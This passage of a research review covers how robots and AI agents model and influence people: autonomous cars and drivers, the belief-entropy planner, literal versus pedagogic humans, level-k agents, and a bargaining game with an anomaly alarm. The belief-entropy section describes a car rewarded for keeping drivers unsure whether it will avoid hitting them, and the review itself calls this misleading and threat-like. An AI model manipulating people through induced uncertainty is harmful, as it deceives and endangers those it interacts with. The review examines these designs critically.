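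Drivers may also have learned that the car avoids collisions. In the example above, a driver who keeps going gets 10 if the car backs off and −90 if it doesn't, while a driver who slows down gets 4 either way. A driver who is more than 94% sure that the car will back off does better by keeping going. A few encounters in which the car backs off could be enough to make drivers that sure.

An earlier experiment, *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), used an online game to study this kind of bullying. A person and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends 20 times. A car with a fixed cautious policy had to back off whenever the person drove on, even when the car had the right of way. An alternative car punished people for how they had behaved in earlier rounds. Sagheb and colleagues cite this work as evidence that robots quickly lose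 their influence in repeated driving games.

A third possibility is that people took risks because they would lose only points in a crash. If the collision penalty in the example were 10,000 instead of 100, the driver would have to be more than 99.94% sure that the car would back off. Real drivers should therefore need far more experience with a car before they start to test it.

However, people also play this kind of game with real vehicles, despite the danger. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which pedestrians faced a physical self-driving vehicle. A model called Sequential Chicken, in which two parties on a collision course repeatedly choose whether to give way, could explain their behavior. But the participants may have trusted the researchers not to let the vehicle hit them, so the experiment is only partial evidence of how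 people behave on a busy street.

### Making the car less predictable

If drivers stop yielding because they can predict the car, the car may keep its influence over them by becoming harder to predict. Sagheb and colleagues proposed three ways to do this.

The simplest approach adds random noise to the car's steering and acceleration. The designer limits the noise so that, according to the planner's predictions, it is unlikely to cause a collision.

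Another method, state entropy, gives the car a bonus for taking a path unlike its earlier ones. The planner estimates how different the new path is by measuring its distance from the most similar earlier path.

The most ambitious method, belief entropy, rewards the car for keeping the driver unsure about what it wants, and in particular whether it wants to avoid a collision. It adds a term to the car's total reward:

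$$R_R = \sum_t r_R + \lambda H(b)$$

Here *b* is the driver's belief about the car's aims after this meeting, *H* is the entropy of that belief, which measures how uncertain it is, and λ is the weight the designer gives to uncertainty. Suppose the driver considers only two possibilities, that the car will avoid a collision or that it won't. The entropy is 1 bit when the driver thinks both are equally likely, 0.33 bits when they are 94% sure the car will avoid a collision, and 0.08 bits when they are 99% sure. With λ at 10, the car would give up to 6.7 points of its ordinary reward to move a driver from 94% back to 50%.

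The researchers first tried all three methods on five types of simulated driver, with 100 meetings each. Belief entropy slowed every type more than the original planner or the noise did. Two of the types imitated the people from the simulator experiment, one using their first four highway meetings and the other their last four. Neither of these two types could learn about the altered car, so tests on them could not show whether real drivers would eventually adapt to it as well.

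For a test with people, Sagheb and colleagues replaced the car with a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower, while the drone repeatedly crossed their path. If a person insisted on going first, the drone reversed. Each person met two drones, 25 times each. The original drone always gave way when the person came within a set distance. The drone with belief entropy switched at random between giving way at a shorter distance and at a longer one.

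The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time reversing, which the researchers interpret as more influence over people. But it sometimes waits until a person is closer, so it may reverse less because of its own rule, even if people walk exactly as before. The statistical test also counts each crossing separately, although the same 11 people made all of them. It includes 328 pairs of crossings, when the design should have produced 275. People seemed to push the original drone harder as they got to know it, but the change between the first eight and last eight crossings was not significant (p = 0.09).

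### Modelling how the driver changes

The 2025 paper describes the same drone experiment again and adds a more general planner. This one models the driver in three parts:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t), \qquad z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t), \qquad \phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

The driver's action *a*_H depends on the traffic situation *s* and on their current strategy *z*, such as driving defensively. The strategy changes in response to the car's action *a*_R, according to a rule φ, such as "become defensive if the car merges in front". The rule can change too, so after several merges the driver may start to speed up whenever the car moves towards their lane.

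Sagheb and colleagues show that the original planner is a simplified version of the new one that replaces *z* with the car's own plan and leaves out φ. Other existing planners track *z* but treat φ as constant, so they can follow a driver who becomes more defensive but not one who starts to respond to merging in a new way. The new planner can account for whether a merge now will make the driver harder to influence later.

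The car observes the physical situation but not *z* or φ, so it estimates them from the driver's actions, as in a POMDP. Finding the exact best plan takes too much computation, so the planner approximates it by sampling possible futures.

In one simulation, the driver began as the follower but took the lead once the car had merged in front in more than three of the last six meetings. After a crash, the driver went back to following. Over 100 meetings, the new planner slowed this driver more than the original planner did and had fewer collisions. In three other simulated tasks, it also did better than a planner that tracked only *z*. But in the driving test, the planner's model included exactly the two roles the simulated driver could play, while real people can change in ways the designer hasn't listed.

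The researchers then had 20 college-age people drive in the simulator with three versions of the car: the original, one with random noise, and one with the new planner. Each person met each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The drivers made less progress with the new planner than with either of the other versions in both settings. The new planner had the fewest collisions at the intersection and about as many as the noisy version on the highway.

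People rated the new planner as harder to predict than the other two and agreed more strongly that they had changed their driving because of it. Its reward was the same as the original car's, with no bonus for being unpredictable, so its unpredictability seems to have come from planning around the driver's reactions. Adding noise did not have this effect, perhaps because it makes the car's path less steady without changing the manoeuvre. A driver who knows the car is about to merge can still go around it even if it wobbles.

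The new planner kept more of its influence during a single experiment, but these results don't show what would happen over months of commuting, or if drivers could share their experiences with other drivers. Each test also involved only one machine and one person. With more people, the planner has to track a strategy and a rule for each person, and the computation grows quickly.

### The case against an unreadable car

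Robot designers usually try to make a machine's intentions clear so that the people around it can plan. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that belief entropy instead obscures those intentions, and that robots using it may mislead people. The method is also close to a threat, because it slows drivers by leaving them unsure whether the car will avoid hitting them.

A car that behaves in ways other drivers don't expect may also cause crashes. In *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, a report for the US road safety regulator, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) mention early signs that other drivers may be more likely to hit automated cars from behind. One suggested reason is that these cars obey traffic laws more strictly than drivers expect. A car that also gave way inconsistently could add to this problem.

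Sagheb and colleagues' work supports a partial reply. Any car influences the people around it, and one that always yields may teach them to drive aggressively. The new planner also reduced collisions at the simulated intersection, so a less predictable car is not necessarily more dangerous. The limit on random noise is a weaker safeguard. It rules out actions that would probably cause a collision if the driver responded as the planner predicts, but people in the first experiment yielded less as they gained experience. If the prediction is wrong, an action within the limit may still be unsafe.

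### Helping people understand the machine

A robot can also use a model of how people learn to make itself easier to understand. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues did this in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), with a robot arm that people steered by hand gestures. A new user may not realise, for example, that the arm drifts to one side, and will learn this only by watching it.

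The researchers recorded 12 people learning to steer the arm. They couldn't observe what these people believed about the arm, so they assumed everyone acted almost optimally given their current beliefs, and trained a neural network to infer how those beliefs changed. The robot then used the network to choose movements that would correct a new user's beliefs sooner.

Ten other people steered the arm around four points in a diamond pattern, with and without this teaching. The teaching robot at first exaggerated the arm's drift, which made the drift easier to notice. People's commands were significantly closer to ideal with teaching (p = 0.001), but they didn't feel that they had improved or that they understood the arm better, perhaps because each attempt lasted only about a minute. The robot contributed half of every movement during teaching, so the experiment does not show how well people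 would have steered alone afterwards.

In this task, the robot and the person both benefit when the person understands the robot. But in Sagheb and colleagues' driving task, a driver who understands the car better gets past it more often, so the car has an incentive to stay hard to understand. Tian and colleagues also assume that people ignore the robot's choices, which would be a poor assumption about drivers. They list self-driving cars as a case that needs further work.

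### Evidence from real roads

There is little evidence that individual drivers change their behaviour as they get to know real driverless cars, and most of it is anecdotal or compares different drivers at one point in time. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* quotes a driver who goes ahead of Waymo's robotaxis even when the cars have the right of way, because "I know that automatic car is gonna stop." Participants in *It’s just another car driving* also described road users who cut in front of automated cars, slowed them down or crossed recklessly ahead of them.

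The largest comparison is by Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*. They searched 25,906 short recordings from Waymo's cars for moments when a driver changed lanes and cut in front of another vehicle:

| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
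| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Drivers who cut in typically left Waymo's cars about two metres less room than they left human drivers, although the very shortest gaps were more common in front of humans. Among cut-ins in front of vehicles travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median gap was still shorter for Waymo's cars, at 7.51 metres compared with 9.25 for human drivers. The researchers suggest that some drivers deliberately exploit the car's caution, while others have unconsciously come to feel that a short gap in front of a smoothly braking car is safe.

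The difference may also have a simpler cause. Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo car were typically 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for those who cut in front of a human driver. A driver who is pulling away needs less room, and comparing only cases where the vehicle behind was going the same speed does not remove this difference in relative speed. Alhuraish and colleagues also note that Waymo's cars leave more space ahead of them, which may affect the gaps that drivers accept. The recordings do not follow the same drivers over time, so they can't show whether drivers learned.

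Jenness and colleagues found no such effect in an on-road experiment in Maryland. They drove the same Cadillac on 48 highway trips, sometimes unmarked and sometimes with "self-driving" signs and equipment on the roof. The markings made no significant difference to how often drivers cut in closely or tailgated. But drivers were more cautious when passing the marked car. They took 5.5 to 6 seconds on average, compared with about 4.5 seconds for the unmarked one, and 4.8% moved a lane further away, compared with 2.5%.

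Although the report came out in 2026, the trips took place in 2019, when no company was testing self-driving cars in the area. The drivers had little chance to learn how such a car behaves, and Jenness and colleagues warn that people may respond differently once these cars are familiar. In contrast, *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports that 18 people in a Dutch field test accepted smaller gaps around a car that appeared to be automated. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes another study in which drivers changed their behaviour only when they could see that a car was automated. This suggests that people respond to how a car looks as well as how it drives.

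Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether self-driving cars should vary their behaviour slightly to be harder to exploit, as long as they still avoid collisions. Waymo has instead made its cars more forceful. According to MotorBiscuit's *3 Waymo Crash and Standoff Traps SF Neighborhood*, a software update was meant to make them "confidently assertive", which a representative called necessary for expanding in San Francisco's busy traffic. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that the cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck.

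Drivers are likely to respond to such changes. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study, found that people drove differently depending on whether an automated car yielded, refused to yield or reacted to them. A planner that learned about drivers from their encounters with an older, more cautious Waymo could therefore mispredict how they will treat the current one.

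## A helper robot that misjudges whether a person is teaching it

A household robot and the person it helps usually want the same outcome, unlike a driver and a car built to slow that driver down. But the robot may have to work out what the person wants from their actions. A literal person just does the task, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that also show the robot what they want. The robot has to assume the person is one or the other, and it can be wrong even though nobody is trying to mislead it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse.

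### Four pairings

In level-k terms, each type of person or robot responds to the type one level below:

| | Level | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 0 | Does the task without considering the robot |
| Literal robot | 1 | Infers the goal, assuming the person is literal |
| Pedagogic person | 2 | Chooses actions that help a literal robot infer the goal |
| Pedagogic robot | 3 | Infers the goal, assuming the person is pedagogic |

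Earlier work such as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) favoured the pedagogic robot, because a robot can learn faster from someone who is teaching if it takes the teaching into account. But the robot may meet a person who isn't teaching. If *H* is the person, *R* the robot, and *U* the payoff they share, Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairings always rank as follows (they number the levels differently):

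$$U(H_2, R_3) \ge U(H_2, R_1) \ge U(H_0, R_1) \ge U(H_0, R_3)$$

The proof has three steps, each changing only one member of the pair. With a pedagogic person, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best response to that person. With a literal robot, the pedagogic person does at least as well as the literal one, because they chose their actions to improve on literal behaviour with that robot. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because it is the best response to that person.

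A robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching it never does better than one that wrongly assumes the person isn't. A pedagogic person has adapted to the literal robot, so their teaching helps even if the robot doesn't recognise it. When a pedagogic robot meets a literal person, neither has adapted to the other, and the robot treats the person's choices as messages when they aren't.

The second step works only because the payoff is shared. In the driving game, a driver who improved their own result would make the car's worse. The person can teach imperfectly, as long as they do no worse than a literal person would. But the robot has to make a true best response, which requires an accurate model of the person.

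### A person crossing a lawn

In an example from Milli and Dragan, a robot watches someone walk and has to guess whether the grass is off limits. Someone who wants to protect the grass always takes the pavement. A literal person who doesn't care about the grass is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person who doesn't care always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that the grass is fine and then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot calculates

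$$P(\text{fine} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1} = 0.67$$

and still guesses that the grass is fine. A pedagogic robot replaces the 0.5 with 0, because a teacher would have walked on the grass, and concludes that the grass is off limits. The table shows how often each robot guesses correctly, starting from 80% and from 60%.

| Person | Robot | Starts 80% sure | Starts 60% sure |
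|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 100% | 100% |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 80% | 100% |
| Literal | Literal | 80% | 70% |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 60% | 70% |

When the robot starts 60% sure that the grass is allowed, its assumption about whether the person is teaching doesn't change its guess. Seeing the person on the pavement lowers the literal robot's estimate to 43%, so both robots guess that the grass is off limits.

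When the pedagogic robot starts 80% sure, it does worst with a literal person, who takes the pavement 40% of the time for no particular reason. It does 20 percentage points better than the literal robot if the person is pedagogic and 20 points worse if they are literal, so it is the better choice on average if more than half of people teach. The literal robot is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know how many people teach and wants to avoid the worst result.

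### People who were asked to teach

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on routes recorded for *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), a study first presented in 2016. Sixty people recruited online moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or took away 2 points, which made eight possible patterns. One group played only to earn points. The other group knew that someone else would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

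The teaching group walked over a greater variety of safe tiles and, on average, went back to places they had already visited 1.4 times, compared with 0.1 times in the literal group. The robots had to infer from each route which tiles were safe. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with the literal group than the literal robot did with the teaching group.

The theory also predicts that the pedagogic robot will do best with the teaching group. Instead, the literal robot was slightly more accurate, though not significantly. Yet the pedagogic model fitted the behavior of 70.0% of the teaching group better than the literal model did. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group.

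Some people in the teaching group may have acted literally. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% of people taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate, so literal behavior in the teaching group explains only part of the result.

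They also tried a model in which each person mixes literal and pedagogic moves. An even mix predicted the teaching group far better than either original model, but using it did not make the pedagogic robot more accurate. They conclude that people also differed from the models in unidentified ways, which harmed the literal robot less than the pedagogic one.

### Why better predictions can lead to worse guesses

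A human model gives the probability of each action for a given goal, but the robot has to infer the probability of each goal from a given action. A model can therefore score well by predicting the actions people take whatever their goal, and still be wrong about the few actions that distinguish one goal from another.

Milli and Dragan prove that the two kinds of accuracy can conflict, using nine invented observations:

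| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person has goal A | 2 times | 1 time | Never |
| Person has goal B | Never | 2 times | 4 times |

An accurate model gives action 2 a probability of one-third under either goal. If the robot starts out thinking the goals are equally likely, seeing action 2 tells it nothing. A less accurate model swaps the probabilities of actions 2 and 3 under goal B, which makes the nine observed actions only a quarter as probable. But a robot that uses this model is 67% sure of goal B after seeing action 2, and B was the goal in two of those three cases. The probability it gives to the nine correct goals together is 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the accurate model. (The published calculation has one factor too many, but the conclusion holds after correction.)

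The less accurate model does better here because its error offsets an error in the robot's starting assumption. The robot starts by treating the goals as equally likely, although B was the goal in six of the nine cases. If it started with a probability of two-thirds for B, the accurate model would do better, by 0.148 to 0.128. So a more accurate human model can make a robot perform worse when some of the robot's other assumptions are wrong.

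Later papers differ on how much this matters in practice. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that a tiny error in the human model can in theory cause a large error in the inferred goal, but in its experiments inference consistently improved as the model came closer to real behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they conclude from a mathematical analysis that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large ones in the inferred goal.

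*AssistanceZero* (2025) found a similar gap between prediction and usefulness in a version of Minecraft where a program helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. The human model that best predicted people's actions simply imitated them, but its small mistakes added up. Working alone for ten minutes, it finished 41% of a house, while people finished 80%. Adding planning to this model made its predictions slightly worse but raised the figure to 75%, and models with planning seemed to produce the best helpers. The researchers compared the helpers using simulated people, then tested one of the helpers trained on a model with planning with real players. The players rated it 3.1 out of 5, while they gave 1.7 to a program that imitated a human helper and 4.0 to an actual human helper.

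### A robot that stops at level 3

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac made a new case for the pedagogic robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026). In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks and have already stacked two. The person wants either both remaining blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns the pair a point, and each wrong one loses them a point.

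Suppose the robot starts with a 20% estimate that the person wants both blocks at the side. A person who does want this places the third block there. But a literal person with the other goal would do the same half the time, so the literal robot's estimate rises only to 33%, and it puts the last block on top. If the person had put the third block on top instead, the robot would have put the last one at the side, so the person can't get the shape they want either way. The same happens whenever the robot's starting estimate is below one-third.

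A level-3 robot treats the third block as a signal. If the person places the block at the side, the robot infers that they want both blocks there. If they place it on top, the robot infers the other goal. With a pedagogic person, the robot completes the right shape whatever it believed at the start.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that going beyond level 3 gains nothing under three conditions. Each goal must have its own signals, so the best action for a pedagogic person with one goal is never also the best for someone with another. Signalling must not stop the pair from earning as much as they could if the robot had known the goal from the start. The person and the robot must also become so precise that they always choose the better option, however small its advantage. The pair then earns the highest possible payoff at level 3, so further levels cannot improve on it.

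The level-3 robot relies on the demanding assumption that people always act on very small differences in average score. A level-2 person chooses signals by imagining a literal robot that occasionally makes mistakes. Suppose this imagined robot wrongly puts the last block at the side 3.5% of the time after the person uses the side, and almost never makes a mistake after the person uses the top. Someone who wants one block in each place then gains only 0.07 points on average by starting with the top.

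### When the person does not teach

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test their robot with people or simulate a person who doesn't teach, but the payoffs in their example show what would happen. With a starting estimate of 20%, the pair's average score is:

| | Literal robot | Level-3 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Literal person | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The level-3 robot again does worst with a literal person. Someone who wants one block in each place starts at the side half the time, and the robot then builds the wrong shape. As on the lawn, the level-3 robot does better on average if more than half of people teach. That threshold depends heavily on the starting estimate. It rises to almost 90% when the estimate is 5% and falls to about 14% when the estimate is 30%.

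Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a level-3 robot gives people more control over the outcome even if its model of them is wrong. In the block example, the level-3 robot gives both blocks at the side to anyone who wants them there, whether or not that person means to teach. It fails only people who want the more common shape and happen to start at the side, and they can avoid this by starting at the top. People who want the less common shape have no such workaround with the literal robot. This is a good argument for the level-3 robot if people use it often enough to learn how it interprets them, but a first-time user may not know that the order of the blocks matters.

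A designer can also make teaching easier. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had a robot show which action it thought should come next, for example by looking towards it. Their user studies found that this feedback can help people teach better and understand what the robot can do. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that existing methods often assume the person knows exactly what the robot believes. Their method instead models the person's possibly mistaken estimate of the robot's belief.

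Another option is to depend less on teaching. People making pancakes and people making muffins both begin by mixing batter, so even a careful observer can't tell them apart at that stage. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) steers the person towards points where different goals require different actions. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, it inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods. It assumes that people don't change their goal partway through.

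### When the person tries to read the program

People also try to work out their AI partner's goal. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, using a grid where a person and a program could each reach two goals, a star and a triangle. The pair scored only if both reached the same symbol, and they could communicate only through their moves.

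The researchers first recorded 190 people playing and trained a model to predict their moves. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 45% for a model that assumed people take the shortest path. The trained model served as their level-0 person, who ignores the program's goal. Their level-1 person infers the program's goal by assuming it moves as people do.

When real people watched programs that were not designed to make their goals clear, they identified the goal only 55 to 60% of the time, barely better than guessing. They did much better when the program chose its moves to make its goal clear to a level-1 person.

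Yu and colleagues then trained one program to work with the level-0 person and another to work with the level-1 person. These are the average scores with simulated people, in the main grid and in a simpler one:

| Simulated person | Program's assumption | Main grid | Simpler grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the program's goal | Person infers it | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Infers the program's goal | Person ignores it | 0.66 | 0.73 |
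| Ignores the program's goal | Person ignores it | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Ignores the program's goal | Person infers it | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The worst result in both grids came from wrongly assuming that the person was trying to read the program. This mistake resembles a robot wrongly assuming that a person is teaching it. Milli and Dragan's proof doesn't strictly apply here, because the level-1 person responds to an imagined program that moves like a human rather than to the real one. That may be why the middle two rows change order in the simpler grid.

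When 400 real people each played 30 games in the main grid with one of five programs, however, the program that expected them to infer its goal did significantly better than the other four. A test with 300 people in the simpler grid also favoured this program. In one layout, it began by moving up, which signalled that it was heading for the star, and 10 of its 12 human partners went to the star too. A program trained only by playing with itself moved down, which left its goal unclear, and only 5 of its 13 partners matched its choice.

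So a program can benefit from assuming that people will try to infer its goal, even if they aren't good at it, as long as the program makes its goal easy to infer. Yu and colleagues assumed that the way people infer goals stays the same, but they acknowledge that it may change as people spend more time with an AI partner.

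## Agents that revise their assumption as they interact

A planner can start with several possible models of a person and update their probabilities as it watches what the person does. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) has a robot estimate a person's level while the two control a machine together. *NestRL* trains an agent with partners who also adapt. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) presents an older design that raises an alarm when an opponent's behaviour fits none of the agent's models.

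| Design | What the agent revises | Test | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascencio Trejo and colleagues | The probabilities of five levels | Two simulated machines | None |
| *NestRL* | A learned summary of the partner's behaviour | Cooking game | 25 |
| Alon and colleagues | Which types of opponent are still possible | Two simulated games | None |

### How quickly to change the estimate

Suppose a person is at either level 1 or level 2, and the planner starts by treating the two as equally likely. The person takes the action expected at their own level 80% of the time and the action expected at the other level 20% of the time. Each action the planner sees is therefore four times as likely at one level as at the other.

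The planner first sees ten level-1 actions. If it assumes that the person's level never changes, each action multiplies the odds in favor of level 1 by four, and they reach about a million to one. If the person then moves to level 2, each level-2 action divides the odds by four, so the planner needs ten in a row to return to even odds.

Another planner allows a 5% chance that the person changes level before each action. If *p* is its current probability for level 1, it first adjusts this to

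$$p' = 0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1 - p)$$

and then updates the odds by a factor of four as before. The adjustment stops the estimate from rising above about 98.3%, and two level-2 actions bring it below one half:

| Level-2 actions in a row | Probability of level 1 if the level never changes | Probability of level 1 with a 5% chance of change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999% | 98.3% |
| 1 | 99.9996% | 78% |
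| 2 | 99.998% | 43% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 16% |
| 10 | 50% | 2% |

A planner that allows for change raises more false alarms. Someone who stays at level 1 still produces a level-2 action one time in five. Two in a row occur after 30 actions on average, and the chance of seeing two in a row within any ten actions is 27%. With the planner that rules out change, the chance that this person's actions ever bring the estimate back to even odds is about one in a million. The false alarms are usually short, because the next level-1 action raises the estimate from 43% to 76%, but at a narrow door a single wrong prediction can cause a collision.

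Lowering the chance of change to 1% makes the planner steadier. The estimate then falls below one half only after three level-2 actions in a row, and a level-1 person takes 155 actions on average to produce such a run. But the planner is also slower to detect a real change. The best setting depends on how often people change level, and the experimental evidence on that is mixed. Most of the Valencia students seemed to switch levels between games, while Nagel found no clear rise in depth over four rounds of the same game.

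### Estimating a level while sharing control

Ascencio Trejo and colleagues apply this idea to a machine that a person and a robot control at the same time. In one of their two tests, the person pushes the end of a two-jointed arm while the robot turns the joints. Both act to bring the arm to rest in a particular position.

The program prepares five candidate models of the person in advance. In the simplest, the person moves the arm as if the robot weren't helping. The program works out the robot's best response to that person, then the best response of a person who expects the robot to act that way, and so on. If each best response counts as one step, the five candidates are at levels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

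Every tenth of a second, the robot simulates how the arm would have moved with each candidate. It measures the gap ρ between this movement and the real one, so it needs no sensor for the person's push. It then updates a running total *R* for each candidate *j* and converts the totals into probabilities:

$$R_t^j = \lambda R_{t-1}^j + \rho_t^j, \qquad p_t^j = \frac{e^{-\beta R_t^j}}{\sum_i e^{-\beta R_t^i}}$$

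A candidate that predicts the movement well keeps a low total and gets a high probability. The number β sets how much the differences between totals matter, and λ is a forgetting factor. When λ is 1, the robot gives all its evidence full weight, like the planner that assumes the level never changes. When λ is lower, older evidence counts for less. In the earlier example, the estimate would fall below one half after five level-2 actions with a λ of 0.9, and after two with a λ of 0.7.

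The forgetting factor, λ, would let the robot follow a person who changes level, but the researchers set it to 1 in both tests. For each interval, their simulated person picked a candidate at random from a mix that stayed the same throughout. The tests therefore show whether the robot can recognise a stable mix of levels. Testing the forgetting factor would require people whose level changes partway through, perhaps because the reward goes up.

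With the arm, the robot always gave the highest probability to the candidate that the simulated person used most, but its estimates were often far from the true mix. One simulated person used the third candidate 83% of the time, but after a minute the robot estimated only 36%. The task may limit what the robot can learn. As the arm settles into position, all five candidates stop pushing, so they predict the same movement and the robot gets almost no new evidence.

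The robot uses the estimate to choose the action with the lowest expected cost across all five candidates, where the cost includes both the distance from the target and the effort of the person and the robot. In the other test, which used a standard mathematical system, this method had a cost of 112, compared with 155 for a robot that averaged its five stored responses and 188 for one that responded only to the most likely candidate. The first robot used far less effort than the other two, but the simulated person worked slightly harder with it. All three robots estimated the person's level in the same way, and the researchers didn't include one that assumed a fixed level. The comparison therefore shows that some ways of using an estimate are better than others, but it doesn't show whether estimating the level is better than assuming it.

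### Training with partners who adapt

Training prepares the *NestRL* agent for partners who respond to what it does, and the agent never calculates a level. The test is a version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks work on opposite sides of a kitchen. They have to complete one of three recipes before time runs out, without talking to each other. Every recipe needs an ingredient from each side.

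Training starts with three hand-written level-0 programs, each of which makes only one recipe. Level-1 agents learn to work with all three, mostly by waiting to see which recipe the partner starts and then joining in. The final, level-2 agent then learns to work with ten of these level-1 agents without being told which one it is playing with. A neural network condenses what the agent has seen over five games with the same partner into a set of numbers, which replace the beliefs that an interactive POMDP would calculate explicitly.

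The agents at each level stop learning before the next level starts, because agents that learn together can develop habits that outsiders don't understand. Pairs that trained together in this game succeeded every time with each other but only 19% of the time with unfamiliar partners.

The finished agent succeeded in 82% of games with ten new level-1 partners, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with level-0 partners. Training with level-1 partners also raised the success rates of five other network designs, from 35–56% to 68–92%, and three of them outperformed the researchers' own design. The choice of training partners therefore seems to matter more than the details of the network.

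Two cooks who each wait for the other will never start, and the level-2 agent learned to avoid this by going first. It committed to a recipe before its partner in 80% of games. In a harder version with six recipes, each partner could make only two of them, and the agent learned to test what its partner could do by picking up an ingredient and holding it. The partner typically picked up an ingredient of its own after 12 steps if the agent's ingredient suited it, and after 29 steps if it didn't. The agent succeeded in 77% of these games, compared with 28 to 41% for the other designs, although those designs had trained only with level-0 partners in this version.

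A program built on the language model GPT-6.1, with no training in the game, succeeded in 89% of games in the simple version and 33% in the harder version. In the harder version, its success rate rose from 16% in the first game with a partner to 46% in the fifth. So it could lead a flexible partner straight away but was slow to work out what a limited partner could do.

The researchers also recruited 25 people online. Each played ten games with the *NestRL* agent and ten with PACE, one of the other designs. The teams completed 80% of games with *NestRL* and 52% with PACE (p = 0.024). Success rose over each set of five games with *NestRL* but stayed flat with PACE. The researchers attribute this to the agent adapting to the person. But the people were learning too, and anyone who noticed that the agent tends to go first could have followed it. The experiment is good evidence that practising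 with responsive partners prepares an agent for people, but it doesn't show that people reason at level 1.

### Opponents who think further than the agent can model

The *NestRL* agent has no model of partners at level 3 or above. This may do little harm in a shared task, because a partner who thinks further ahead still wants the same outcome, but an opponent who thinks further ahead can exploit the agent.

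An agent whose top level is *k* models opponents up to level *k* − 1. An opponent at level *k* + 1 chooses by predicting what a level-*k* agent will do, so a model of this opponent would have to include a model of the agent itself. With such a model, the agent would be at level *k* + 2 and still unable to model an opponent at level *k* + 3. Adding levels raises the limit but doesn't remove it, and an agent with no limit faces the problem of modelling its own model.

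The agent divides all of the probability among the opponents on its list. If the real opponent isn't on the list, the probability goes to whichever listed opponent fits best. Watching for longer doesn't correct this mistake and can make the agent surer of it.

Alon and colleagues demonstrate this with a bargaining game of 12 rounds. Their level numbers are one lower than those used here. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. Some level-0 senders make random offers, while others start low and offer more after a rejection, up to a limit. A level-1 receiver tries to work out which kind of sender it faces. It rejects low offers from a sender who will raise them, but accepts anything from a random sender, since rejecting one offer won't improve the next.

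A level-2 sender exploits this by starting with a fairly high offer, which a sender of the second kind would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and keeps accepting after the sender cuts them sharply. A random sender is exactly as likely to make five offers of 0.1 in a row as any other sequence of five offers (1 in 161,051), even though the repetition may look suspicious. The receiver only compares this probability with the probability under the other types on its list, and the first offer has almost ruled those types out.

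### An alarm for behaviour that fits no model

The remedy is to check both whether each type on the list is a good explanation and whether it is better than the others. The agent simulates many games against each type and compares them with the real game in two ways.

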